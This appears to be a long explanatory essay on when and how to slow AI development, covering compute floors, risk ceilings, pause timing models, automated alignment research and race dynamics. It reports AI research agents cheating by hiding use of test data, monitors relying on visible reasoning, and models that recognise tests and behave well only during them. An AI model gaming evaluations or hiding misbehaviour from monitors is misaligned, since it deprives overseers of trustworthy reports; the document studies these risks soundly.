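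Floors, which fix shares of computing power, make the delay predictable, but the risk still depends on how productive safety research is. A ceiling limits the risk, but the delay then depends on that productivity. In Gan's scenario, a developer that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling falls 25 months behind schedule if safety research is half as productive as the fitted estimate, and 52 months behind if it is a quarter as productive. Either delay would be more than enough to lose a one-year lead.

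The Institute for Progress proposes that policymakers first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a developer crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff into safety research or into spreading existing capabilities. Under this proposal, capability could still improve much faster than it does today.

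### Slowing down early or late

The AI Futures Project wants developers to spend most of the extra time at high levels of capability, because mistakes are most dangerous there and AI systems would be clever enough to help with safety research and governance. It criticises fixed shares of computing power for adding most of the time earlier, when it is worth less.

Gan's scenario also puts most of the danger late, with three-quarters of it in the last three months. Yet a pause usually does the most good at the very start. Gan's rule for a short pause, assuming that development afterwards continues exactly as before, is that an extra month lowers the total hazard if

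m × A > w

where m is the rate at which a month of research removes later hazard, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.39 and w is only 0.002, so a month of waiting removes about 0.117 from the total. Later, less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce, and the current model is more dangerous to keep running. By month 16, an extra month does more harm than good.

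This rule treats safety research as equally productive throughout. Gan also tested cases where stronger models make safety research more productive, or where early knowledge goes out of date. Bostrom's idea that safety progress comes in phases is similar. In each case below, the risk is 75% without a pause, and the pause lasts 12 months, with the freed computing power going to safety research.

| Safety research by the end of the period | Early knowledge still useful by then | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at month 0 | Risk if it starts at the best month |
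| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As productive as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| As productive as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as productive | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only if safety research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades, and even then it lowers the risk by three points. Better research tools arrive too late to help much. By month 12, capability has covered less than a third of its range, so safety research that will eventually be three times as productive as at the start is only about 40% more productive. Most of the remaining productivity gains come in the same few months as most of the danger.

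A risk ceiling can change the best date to start a pause. In the last case in the table, with a looser ceiling of 15% a month, the developer keeps both promises only if the pause starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Researchers learn too little from an earlier pause to protect the final models, and a later one starts after the developer has exceeded the ceiling.

Gan measures "early" from month 0, when AI fully automates software engineering. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive slowing should begin at that point. Gan's results therefore support starting promptly at month 0, but they don't show whether developers should slow down before then.

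Starting sooner has practical advantages. The AI Futures Project warns that a government planning to wait for the milestone might change its mind, or might agree that the milestone has arrived only after developers have passed more dangerous ones. Early rules would also set a precedent and give officials practice. All the project's researchers support a trial of moderate slowing now, though they disagree about anything stronger. Another reason, from Carlsmith, is that if AI makes biological weapons easier to build, the world would be in more danger during a later pause than during an earlier one.

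### Can AI do the safety research?

The case for slowing down late is stronger if advanced AI can do much of the safety research. Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are too few and too slow to solve a hard version of the problem in a short pause. Some people would rather use a pause to enhance human intelligence first, but he expects any biological method to take more than a decade.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examined whether AI models, which already speed up the development of their successors, can also speed up alignment research. Claude looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. The Institute for Progress reports that Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement on the problem, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a similar amount of time.

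*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this work in August to ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one chip. The agent then received scores on three to five tests and tried again.

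The agents never saw the test questions, and they could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model. A separate evaluation rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

Anthropic reports that the agents made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. For every failure, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a test hidden from the agents. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

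Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, and gave them up to eight hours each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the result. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of three points, the best would still score about eight points above average.

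In Anthropic's figures for deception, the agents' lead over humans depends heavily on whether you compare averages or best methods. The agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals closed 20%, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

In the experiment closest to a developer's real problem, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is some evidence that a weaker model can help make a stronger one safer, at least for the ten failures tested.

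Chen and colleagues chose those failures partly because existing tests can measure them. On problems without a good test, people would have to judge the agents' work themselves and might not notice its mistakes. Agents cheated or tried to cheat in 2.4% of about 1,600 runs, for example by hiding their use of test data. Anthropic thinks its monitor caught most of this because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning, but it warns that future models may not. Anthropic also did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training.

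The results show that AI can raise safety scores quickly and cheaply. They do not give Gan's productivity figure, because nobody knows how much a better score on these tests lowers the chance of catastrophe. They also weaken one reason for waiting, since existing models can do some of this work. Stronger models might be more useful on the problems that nobody can yet measure, but people would also find it hardest to check the models' work on those problems.

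### Separating safety from capability

Slowing capability research while protecting safety research requires someone to tell the two apart. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of both. For example, a better way to make a model follow instructions also makes it a better product. Companies know far more about their work than regulators do, so they could relabel capability research as safety research and continue it. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model less capable but did not look for methods that made it more capable, so their study doesn't establish how often safety and capability research overlap.

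The AI Futures Project's main answer is to require companies to publish the safety research they do under the compute floors, including most of the code. A company that used this computing power to improve its models would pay for all of the work but share the benefit with every competitor. Auditors would mostly need to check that the company had published the work, without having to decide what kind of research it was.

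A company that has to publish its experiments may avoid running them on its most advanced systems, so that competitors don't learn how those systems work. The research would then be less relevant to the models where it is most needed. The AI Futures Project would let companies withhold some details, such as a model's architecture. It would also start with a floor of about 5% and raise it towards 25% once the rules were working. The initial floor would be low enough to be harmless even if companies spent all of it on capability.

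Alternatively, companies could keep the research private while auditors estimated how much the research helped the companies' commercial models. The government would then adjust the floor to allow for the overlap.

Some overlap between safety and capability research need not defeat a slowdown. In its own projections, the AI Futures Project assumes that safety research under the floors helps capability as much as another 5% of computing power would, which doubles capability research's effective share from 5% to 10%. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power. Capability research would then run at about 45% of its speed at the usual 50% share, instead of 32%. That is still a considerable slowdown, but a government that wanted to hold research to 32% would have to set stricter floors.

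## What is lost by waiting?

A delay postpones whatever good the later models would have done, and it leaves people exposed for longer to dangers that better AI might have reduced. People alive today lose very little by waiting a few weeks. But if superintelligence would have cured ageing, they could lose more by waiting decades than they would gain from perfect safety. Someone who also counts future generations can accept much longer delays.

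### What a delay postpones

The biggest loss from waiting is probably medical. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, which adds up to 1.2 million a week and 62 million a year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths. He expects it to speed up biology so much that doctors could cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. If a one-week pause delayed the cures by a week, about 1.2 million more people would die.

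That figure is close to an upper limit. As Bostrom points out, new treatments usually have to pass long clinical trials and then take more time to reach people around the world. A pause in AI development hardly delays a treatment that is waiting for its trial results. Hospitals and laboratories can also keep using existing models during a pause, and many have only begun to do so.

A delay also postpones economic growth. If more powerful AI would raise growth from 2% to 5% a year, postponing it by one year would leave incomes about 3% lower in every later year than without the delay. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years under Gan's safest plan, which also takes computing power away from them.

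Developers lose revenue. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year, doubling annually, would take in about $14.4 billion over the next twelve months. If a pause kept its revenue flat for the first six months, it would take in about $11 billion. The difference overstates the loss to society if the company pauses alone, because customers can buy from a competitor. But the company needs the money to pay for chips and staff, so the loss may determine whether it pauses.

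Finally, people would face other dangers for longer without the help of better AI. Bostrom thinks a well-behaved superintelligence could help governments avoid wars and defend people against engineered diseases. He also expects the danger from technologies other than AI to grow.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares AI development to risky heart surgery, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. A patient with advanced heart disease has a small chance of dying on any given day, but the risk adds up. An operation carries a much larger immediate risk but offers many healthy years if it succeeds. Whether and when to operate depends on how dangerous the operation is, how fast surgeons are improving, and how long the patient would live without surgery.

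The analogy fits the paper's person-affecting standpoint, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal standpoint also counts everyone who might be born later. He leaves the impersonal standpoint for future work, along with questions he calls "arcane", such as whether digital minds have moral status.

He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live. With it, he assumes that medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live for about 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

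(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 97%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year estimate. If superintelligence extended average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and suicides.

The 97% limit also assumes that nobody can launch later. A patient might accept a very dangerous operation if it were the only one available, but should wait if surgeons will have a much safer version next year.

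### How long existing people should wait

The best time to launch depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. Some notation is useful:

- m0 is the yearly death rate before the launch, here 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, here 1/1,400.
- p is the chance that launching now would kill everyone.
- s is the rate at which safety work reduces p.

Life expectancy after a successful launch is 1/m1, or 1,400 years. Waiting improves the chance of success at a rate of s × p a year, which is worth s × p/m1 years of life. People also live through the year spent waiting. But a share m0 of them die in that year, and each of those people loses a chance of (1 − p) at 1/m1 years. The gains and losses are equal when

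s × p/m1 + 1 = m0 × (1 − p)/m1

Solving for p gives the waiting rule. People should wait until the risk has fallen to

p* = (m0 − m1)/(s + m0)

and then launch. Appendix A of Bostrom's paper contains the same rule, rearranged to give the waiting time. If the risk starts at p0 and is above p*, the best wait is ln(p0/p*)/s years. This table applies the rule to a starting risk of 50%.

| s | Yearly fall in risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait | Average remaining life |
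| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1% | Already below the limit of 69% | None | 700 years |
| 0.2 | 18% | 10.8% | 7.7 years | 1,038 years |
| 2 | 86% | 1.2% | 1.9 years | 1,322 years |

Launching at once gives an average of 700 years in every row. With s = 0.2, waiting 7.7 years raises that average by more than three centuries, even though about 17% of people would die before the launch.

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour launching sooner. When progress is very slow (s = 0.01), a year of waiting initially adds about 8 years of life expectancy, but deaths during that year take away 17.5. When it is very fast (s = 2), the safety work is nearly finished within two years. The best wait is longest at rates in between. For a starting risk of 50%, it peaks at just under ten years, when safety work reduces the risk by about 8% a year. If safety work reduces the risk by less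 than about 2.3% a year, launching immediately is best.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader recomputed the paper's main table of waiting times and found one misprint. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the table gives a wait of 14.3 years, but it should be about 31.4.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications, one after another. The first is a discount rate of 3% a year, for people who care less about the distant future. The second makes life after the launch twice as good as life today. The third is a mild form of risk aversion, based on health economics research, in which each extra year is worth less to someone who already has many. The waiting times below are his, and the limits in the second column follow from his equations.

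| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking if the alternative is never | Wait from 20% risk, falling 10% a year | Wait from 50% risk, falling 10% a year | Wait from 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| With discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| With discounting and better lives | 72% | None | 6.7 years | None |
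| With risk aversion as well | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting changes the result most. At 3% a year, a life of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and a life of 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice the 40 years people already have, so they should accept much less risk to get it. A 97% risk is therefore acceptable only to someone who values a year in the thirty-first century as highly as next year.

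The better life after the launch might be, the stronger the case for launching earlier, but only up to a point. No matter how good that life might be, people who want it should still wait while safety research is quickly improving their chance of getting it.

Risk aversion matters because few people would bet their life on a coin flip to double its remaining length. Even with risk aversion included, Bostrom's model can favor launching while the risk that everyone dies is still high. If that risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 20.6%. If it falls by 50% a year, the best time is when it reaches 4.2%.

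The waits in the last column of the table range from zero to 29 years, so the model gives little guidance when safety progress is very slow. The waits vary less when progress is faster.

### Who gains from launching sooner

The average of 40 remaining years covers people who should want very different delays. If the risk starts at 50% and s = 0.2, someone who expects to live another 60 years should want to wait about 9.6 years, while someone who expects to live another 10 should want to wait only 2.1. People who are ill, poor or unhappy also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch.

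Prioritarianism gives extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that it favours an earlier launch, because old and sick people may not live long enough to benefit from a later, safer one. The same reasoning applies to people in poor countries, who have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

The opposite conclusion follows if about 70 years is a full life and further years add little. An old person would then have already had most of what matters, while an early launch might deprive a child of it. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people undervalue extra years when they associate old age with illness and loneliness. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.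 This is good evidence that old people value being alive, but it doesn't show how much anyone would value living to 900.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because researchers could then test the real thing and use it to help with their work. One of his scenarios goes through these stages:

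| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the system exists | 5 years | 5% | 39% |
| Intensive work on the finished system | 3.6 months | 70% | 27% |
| Continued fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 20% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 16% |
| Basic research | No limit | 2% | Falls slowly |

With discounting, better lives and risk aversion included, the best pause in this scenario lasts 1.3 years, just long enough to complete the two fast stages. After that, another year of work removes too little risk to make up for the deaths during that year. The best pause is about nine months if the starting risk is 20%, and 5.7 years if it is 99%.

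If people could also speed up the first stage, the best plan in this scenario would be to skip that stage's five years entirely and still pause for 1.3 years afterwards. Superintelligence would then arrive 3.7 years earlier than with no intervention. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should develop the capability quickly, then be ready to slow down before using it widely. He adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

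Gan found that a pause usually does the most good at the start. This conflicts with Bostrom's result because the two make different assumptions. Gan assumes that early safety knowledge keeps its value and that models become dangerous to run well before development ends. Bostrom assumes that researchers can learn most of what they need to know only once the system is finished, and that the system does no harm until someone launches it.

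That second assumption is hard to accept if a finished system could escape or be stolen. A developer that paused with superintelligence in its data centre would need extremely good security throughout. Bostrom does consider a case where dangerous AI applications double everyone's death rate during the pause. If the system already exists and the risk starts at 80%, this shortens the best pause from 6.3 years to 2.6. The calculation includes a general rise in deaths, but not the chance that the paused system itself causes the catastrophe.

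He also models a developer that doesn't know the risk and learns about it from tests. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. The developer then needs a rule for responding to results instead of a fixed launch date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and reduces the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because good results justify launching sooner. A system that recognised the tests and behaved well during them would pass more often than he assumes, and its developer would launch too early.

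### Counting future generations

Bostrom is best known for the opposite emphasis. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he argued that even very long delays in developing technology can be worthwhile from an impersonal standpoint if they reduce existential risk. For example, suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years. Waiting ten million years would lose 1% of that time, and waiting decades would lose almost none of it. Even the longer delay would be worth it if it reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

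Bostrom's 2026 paper cites a model by Binder (2021) that takes the survival of humanity as its goal. Binder's condition is that people should launch when further safety work improves the chance of a successful launch, in proportional terms, only as fast as other dangers threaten to wipe humanity out. If b is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, and the risk from the launch falls steadily at rate s, this happens when the launch risk reaches

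p* = b/(s + b)

This is almost the same formula as before, with humanity's extinction rate in place of one person's death rate. An individual has about a 2.5% chance of dying in a given year. If humanity's yearly chance of extinction is 0.1%, it can wait much longer. With a starting risk of 50% and s = 0.1, existing people should launch after about 9.5 years, when the risk is 19%. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should wait about 39 years, until the risk is 1%. If other dangers carried a 1% yearly chance of extinction, that wait would shrink to 17 years.

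Concern for future generations can also count against delay. Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that humanity may be in a "time of perils", rich enough to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten this period and so improve the chance of long-term survival, even if it made the next few years more dangerous. The argument depends on people becoming safer as they grow richer, which may not hold for AI if safety research needs time more than money.

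The choice of standpoint drew the strongest criticism in the forum discussion. One critic argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a tiny chance of immortality. The critic added that existing people care what happens after they die, and that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and even longer for nuclear waste. Bostrom replied that he does not consider the person-affecting view correct on its own, but sees it as one part of a more complicated morality, worth examining separately. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future ones, whom they often leave with large debts.

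How long to wait depends on how much weight future people should get. Another reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait increased from eight months to 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%. These people would still expect to live for about 1,000 years. For people willing to give up half their life expectancy, the wait was at least 28 years in every case the reader tested.

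Even a small amount of concern for future people turns many of Bostrom's short waits into waits of a decade or more, so the exact amount matters less than the forum debate suggests.

### Growth against extinction

In 2024, the economist Charles Jones published a model of a similar choice in terms of income, which *The AI Dilemma* (Houlden, 2024) explains for non-economists. In the model, society chooses in advance how many years to leave AI on. While AI is on, incomes grow unusually fast, but there is a fixed chance of extinction each year. Once society turns it off, both the growth and the danger stop.

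Bostrom notes that the answer is highly sensitive to how quickly extra income loses its value. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose AI brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction each year, and people value a year of life at six times their annual income. The best number of years is the one that maximises

chance of survival × well-being at the final income

If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, society should leave AI on for 40 years. People would become about 55 times richer if they survived, but the total chance of extinction would be 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the previous one, society should turn AI off after about four and a half years. Incomes would then be 57% higher, and the chance of extinction would be about 4%.

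Earlier work by Jones explains why richer societies should be more careful. With Robert Hall, he argued in 2007 that extra consumption loses value quickly as people get richer, while extra years of life do not. Rich societies therefore spend a growing share of their income on health. In 2016 he extended the argument to economic growth, which a rich society may want to restrain or redirect towards safety.

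Lost growth alone is a fairly weak argument against a delay, at least for people in rich countries, because extra income is a poor reason to risk one's life when one is already comfortable. Extra years of life are a much better reason. In Jones's 2024 model, people should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. The stronger argument against a delay therefore depends on whether AI would really extend lives by a lot.

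### Consent and fates worse than death

The surgery analogy fails on consent, because a heart patient can refuse the operation but nobody can opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he would instead require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

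He also doubts that they would give it. He expects that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, but his guess is a useful reminder that the 97% figure comes from multiplying years and probabilities, without asking anyone.

In a related objection on the forum, Jan Kulveit argued that the analysis leaves the decision to a social planner who ignores the patient's own wishes, such as wanting the world not to end. Bostrom answered that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, just as a patient can use a doctor's analysis and still make the final decision. He also expects the real decision to come from a process that is neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks it helps people to know which way to try to influence it.

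That reply supports the calculation, but it doesn't entitle a developer to act on it. A patient can accept a 20% risk of death for themselves, but a company that launched an AI system at that level of risk would be imposing it on billions of other people.

Kulveit also mentioned people's hopes for their children. Bostrom had concluded in his paper that family ties may roughly cancel out, because grandparents might want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while grandchildren might want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. Häggström points out that this argument covers only family members who are already alive.

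Another reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that extinction isn't the worst possible outcome, because powerful people might use obedient AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Counting such outcomes can greatly lower the acceptable risk. In the simple choice, the limit would fall from 97% to about 49% if failure were as bad as 1,400 good years are good.

### Living longer without superintelligence

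Several readers complained that the paper says too little about other ways to extend life. One wanted estimates of how likely biotechnology is to achieve this in the next 20 to 40 years. Others suggested cryonics, which preserves people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

Bostrom agreed that progress in either cryonics or longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer for superintelligence. He thought there was a somewhat decent chance that existing cryonic methods already preserve people well enough, but very few people sign up for them. Longevity medicine would be easier to spread, though it has made slow progress so far. He hoped AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and gave this as another reason to pause late.

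Bostrom's paper includes scenarios where death rates fall to their lowest level before the launch. In one of them, where the system already exists and the starting risk is 80%, the best pause lengthens from 6.3 years to 18. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, it lengthens to almost 34 years. But the paper doesn't estimate how likely medicine is to lower death rates that far, so the critics are right that its main results leave out an important alternative.

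Bostrom told his critics that the person-affecting view would probably favour much slower and more cautious AI development if people could become safe both individually and as a civilisation. His case for speed depends on the belief that nothing but AI will save most people now alive.

### Weeks, a year and decades

The loss from a delay depends so much on its length that a single argument about "pausing AI" is not very useful. The table assumes a starting risk of 20%. Its last two columns show how much a delay must reduce that risk to be worthwhile. The first is for existing people who would otherwise gain 1,400 years of life. The second is for someone who cares only whether humanity survives and puts other extinction risks at 0.1% a year.

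| Delay | Deaths worldwide at the present rate | Average person's chance of dying meanwhile | Reduction needed for existing people | Reduction needed for humanity's survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four weeks | 4.8 million | 0.2% | 0.15 points | 0.006 points |
| One year | 62 million | 2.5% | 2 points | 0.08 points |
| Twenty years | 1.2 billion | 39% | Even zero risk is not enough | 1.6 points |

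A four-week delay only has to reduce the risk from 20% to 19.85% to be justified, so a developer that finds something alarming in its final pre-launch tests should almost always delay the launch to investigate. The lost revenue may matter a lot to the company, but it is a weak reason to risk everyone's life.

To justify a year's delay, safety research would have to remove about a tenth of the risk, lowering it from 20% to 18%. That reduction is well within the range that Gan and Bostrom assume, but nobody has shown that research can achieve it. If it can't, the delay could result in tens of millions of avoidable deaths, on the optimistic view of what AI would do for medicine.

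The starting risk determines whether existing people could accept a delay of decades. Even if the delay made AI perfectly safe, they could accept at most 2.1 years at a starting risk of 5%, 9.2 years at 20%, and 59 years at 75%. The AI Futures Project uses 75% as an illustrative figure, and someone who believes it could support delaying superintelligence until 2040 without giving any weight to future generations.

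## Could slowing down make things worse?

Slowing down can make things worse if other people respond badly to it. A careless developer may overtake a careful one that paused. Unused chips and methods may build up and cause a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. Whoever enforces the pause may gain dangerous powers, and a pause that seems pointless may turn people against the next one. These are mostly objections to long pauses or to pauses that bind only some competitors. They are weak objections to a company spending a few months of its lead on safety.

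### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People often describe the race to superintelligence as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would rather hold back together than both race, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so they race. In a stag hunt, each side does best by matching the other. Hunters who cooperate can catch a stag, but a hunter who expects the others to wander off does better to catch a hare. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable.

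Carlsmith's example, with its extinction risks of 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does and 10% if neither rushes, can be either game. Which one it is depends on how much the government minds who is in charge afterwards. Suppose it gives a score of 100 to a surviving world that it leads, 30 to one that its rival leads, and 65 to one in which neither rushed. Suppose also that each side has an even chance of finishing first if both rush. The expected scores, counting extinction as zero, are:

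| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 58.5 | 12 |
| Rush | 50 | 31 |

This is a stag hunt, because each government does best by doing what its rival does. A government that scored a rival-led world at zero and the shared world at 50 would instead face a prisoner's dilemma, since holding back together would be worth only 45, less than rushing while the rival held back. If the shared world always scores halfway between a world the government leads and one its rival leads, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when the rival-led world scores below about 11. With these probabilities, only a government that sees hardly any value in a rival-led world would want to rush when its rival holds back.

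Mutual restraint can still be hard to reach. With the scores in the table, a government should hold back only if it is at least 69% confident that its rival will too. If it scored a rival-led world at 60 instead of 30, it would need only 37% confidence. Carlsmith warns that expectations can be self-fulfilling, because a government that announces its rival will obviously race gives the rival a reason to race. Inspections can help by raising each side's confidence that the other will hold back, even where neither would gain by cheating.

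Carlsmith also describes a case in which both sides should hold back whatever the other does. If a failure by either side would kill everyone and the failures are independent, the chance of survival when both rush is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, compared with 40% when only the rival rushes. A government that scored the rival's world at 60 would then do best to hold back even if the rival rushed.

This depends on the danger being large. If the three probabilities were 10%, 12% and 2%, mutual restraint would be stable only for a government that scored a rival-led world above 84. Governments that think the danger is modest are therefore much more likely to face a prisoner's dilemma and need an agreement with real penalties.

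### Spending a lead and dropping out

If the leading AI company pauses only until its closest competitor catches up, no careless developer overtakes it. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive. It needs no regulator, ends by itself, and is unlikely to become a permanent ban. If the case for caution is clear enough, the competitor may agree to pause too. The main limitation is that leads are short, which leaves little time to pause.

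The fear of a careless successor is a stronger objection to dropping out of the race. In Carlsmith's example, leaving the work to the rival raises the risk from 50% to 60%. Dropping out then lowers the overall risk only if the developer also reduces the rival's risk by more than ten points, perhaps by giving away the safety research it now has time to do. Carlsmith also mentions motives that may be good reasons to stop but don't make the rival any safer, such as refusing to be the one who destroys humanity or following the rule one hopes everyone else would follow.

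Regulation can stop the companies in one country from overtaking one another, but a foreign rival can still overtake them all. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds such a rival to the economic model of safety research. It uses the AI Futures Project's estimates that the leader is about six months ahead and that the follower would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. These estimates can both be true only if the follower gets about 80% of its progress from the leader.

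An invented example shows why. Suppose the follower is 100 points behind. Its own research gains 3.4 points a month, and by copying the leader it also closes 13.2% of the remaining gap each month. It starts at 16.6 points a month, which would close the gap in six months. But as it catches up there is less left to copy, so after six months it is still 31 points behind, and it draws level only after 12. In general,

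catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/d

where d is the share of the gap that the follower copies each month, and u is its speed from copying divided by its speed from its own research when the leader stops. A follower that copied nothing would take about six months, which is also Scher and colleagues' estimate of how long an American pause would last before a Chinese company caught up.

In Gan's scenario, a race between the two countries has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research, the chance falls to 29%. These estimates depend on the first country to finish somehow removing the danger from the other. If both countries finish developing their AI, the pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%, so an unsafe rival can undo nearly all the benefit of one country's caution.

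Some national rules led to a higher global risk than no rule. A monthly risk ceiling, the option the AI Futures Project prefers in principle, lowered the leading country's own risk from 75% to 65% but raised the global risk from 80% to 97%. A rule that confines AI research to older models raised the global risk to 87%. Both rules slow the leader late in development, so the follower catches up when models are most dangerous. Fixed shares of computing power spread the delay out and lowered the global risk to 41%. These figures use invented inputs, but they show that a rule designed for one country can raise the global risk when another is racing.

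Carlsmith adds that a democracy which slows down may lose its lead to an authoritarian state, which might then dominate others permanently. He thinks people worried about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this risk. It counts against a long national slowdown, and against an international one if the terms let the trailing country catch up.

Barnett and Scher (2025) suggest in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the United States could limit the drawbacks of slowing down by stopping first and using its lead to negotiate with other countries. Stopping would be expensive, so it would also be good evidence that Washington took the danger seriously. If the lead turned out to be too small, China would have to stop at the same time. Barnett, Scher and Scher's co-authors on the draft agreement all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that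 favours an international halt.

### Overhang

An overhang builds up because a pause in training doesn't stop factories from making chips or researchers from inventing better methods. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a developer has 16 times as much after a two-year pause. If better methods also keep halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, each unit of computing power becomes eight times as effective. The first training run after the pause could then be equivalent to one with 128 times the computing power of the last run before it. The real figure would probably be lower, because researchers need chips for experiments and would find new methods more slowly during a pause.

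Bostrom worries that a sudden jump in capability after a pause would be more dangerous than steady progress, partly because people would have had no chance to get used to the models in between. In an extreme case, a pause might last until dangerous models could run on ordinary home computers, where nobody could regulate them.

Gan's scenario gives an idea of how large the effect is. The table covers pauses that both countries begin when AI fully automates software engineering. The second column, derived from Gan's equations, is the time the leader then takes to build AI that beats top experts at virtually everything.

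| Length of the pause | Development time after it | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18 months | 80% |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 27% |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 7% |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 2.3% |

After a three-year pause, 18 months' worth of development takes less than four months. Gan's calculation includes the extra danger of moving that fast, but the risk still falls because researchers have had three years to make later models safer. Gan assumes that what they learned still applies to those models, and leaves out Bostrom's point about adaptation. As before, Gan also assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the risk after the two-year pause is 79%.

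When a pause ends, developers could put their surplus chips into safety research, as in Gan's learn-then-replay plan, instead of immediately using all their new chips for capability research. Governments could also require a new safety check at each level of capability, as Carlsmith proposes. Overhang is therefore mainly an objection to long pauses, national or international, that end without any rules for restarting. A company that stops for three months ends up with only about 1.4 times as much computing power as it had before, and its competitors keep releasing models for people to adapt to.

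### How long an agreement can hold

Growing stocks of chips also weaken an agreement while it is in force. Even though the gap between the two paused countries stays the same, a country that cheats later has more chips and needs less time to overtake the other. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to overtake if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheated a year later, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two years. The other country has to discover the cheating and restart within that time.

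Gan works out how long both countries would still want to keep the agreement, in three steps.

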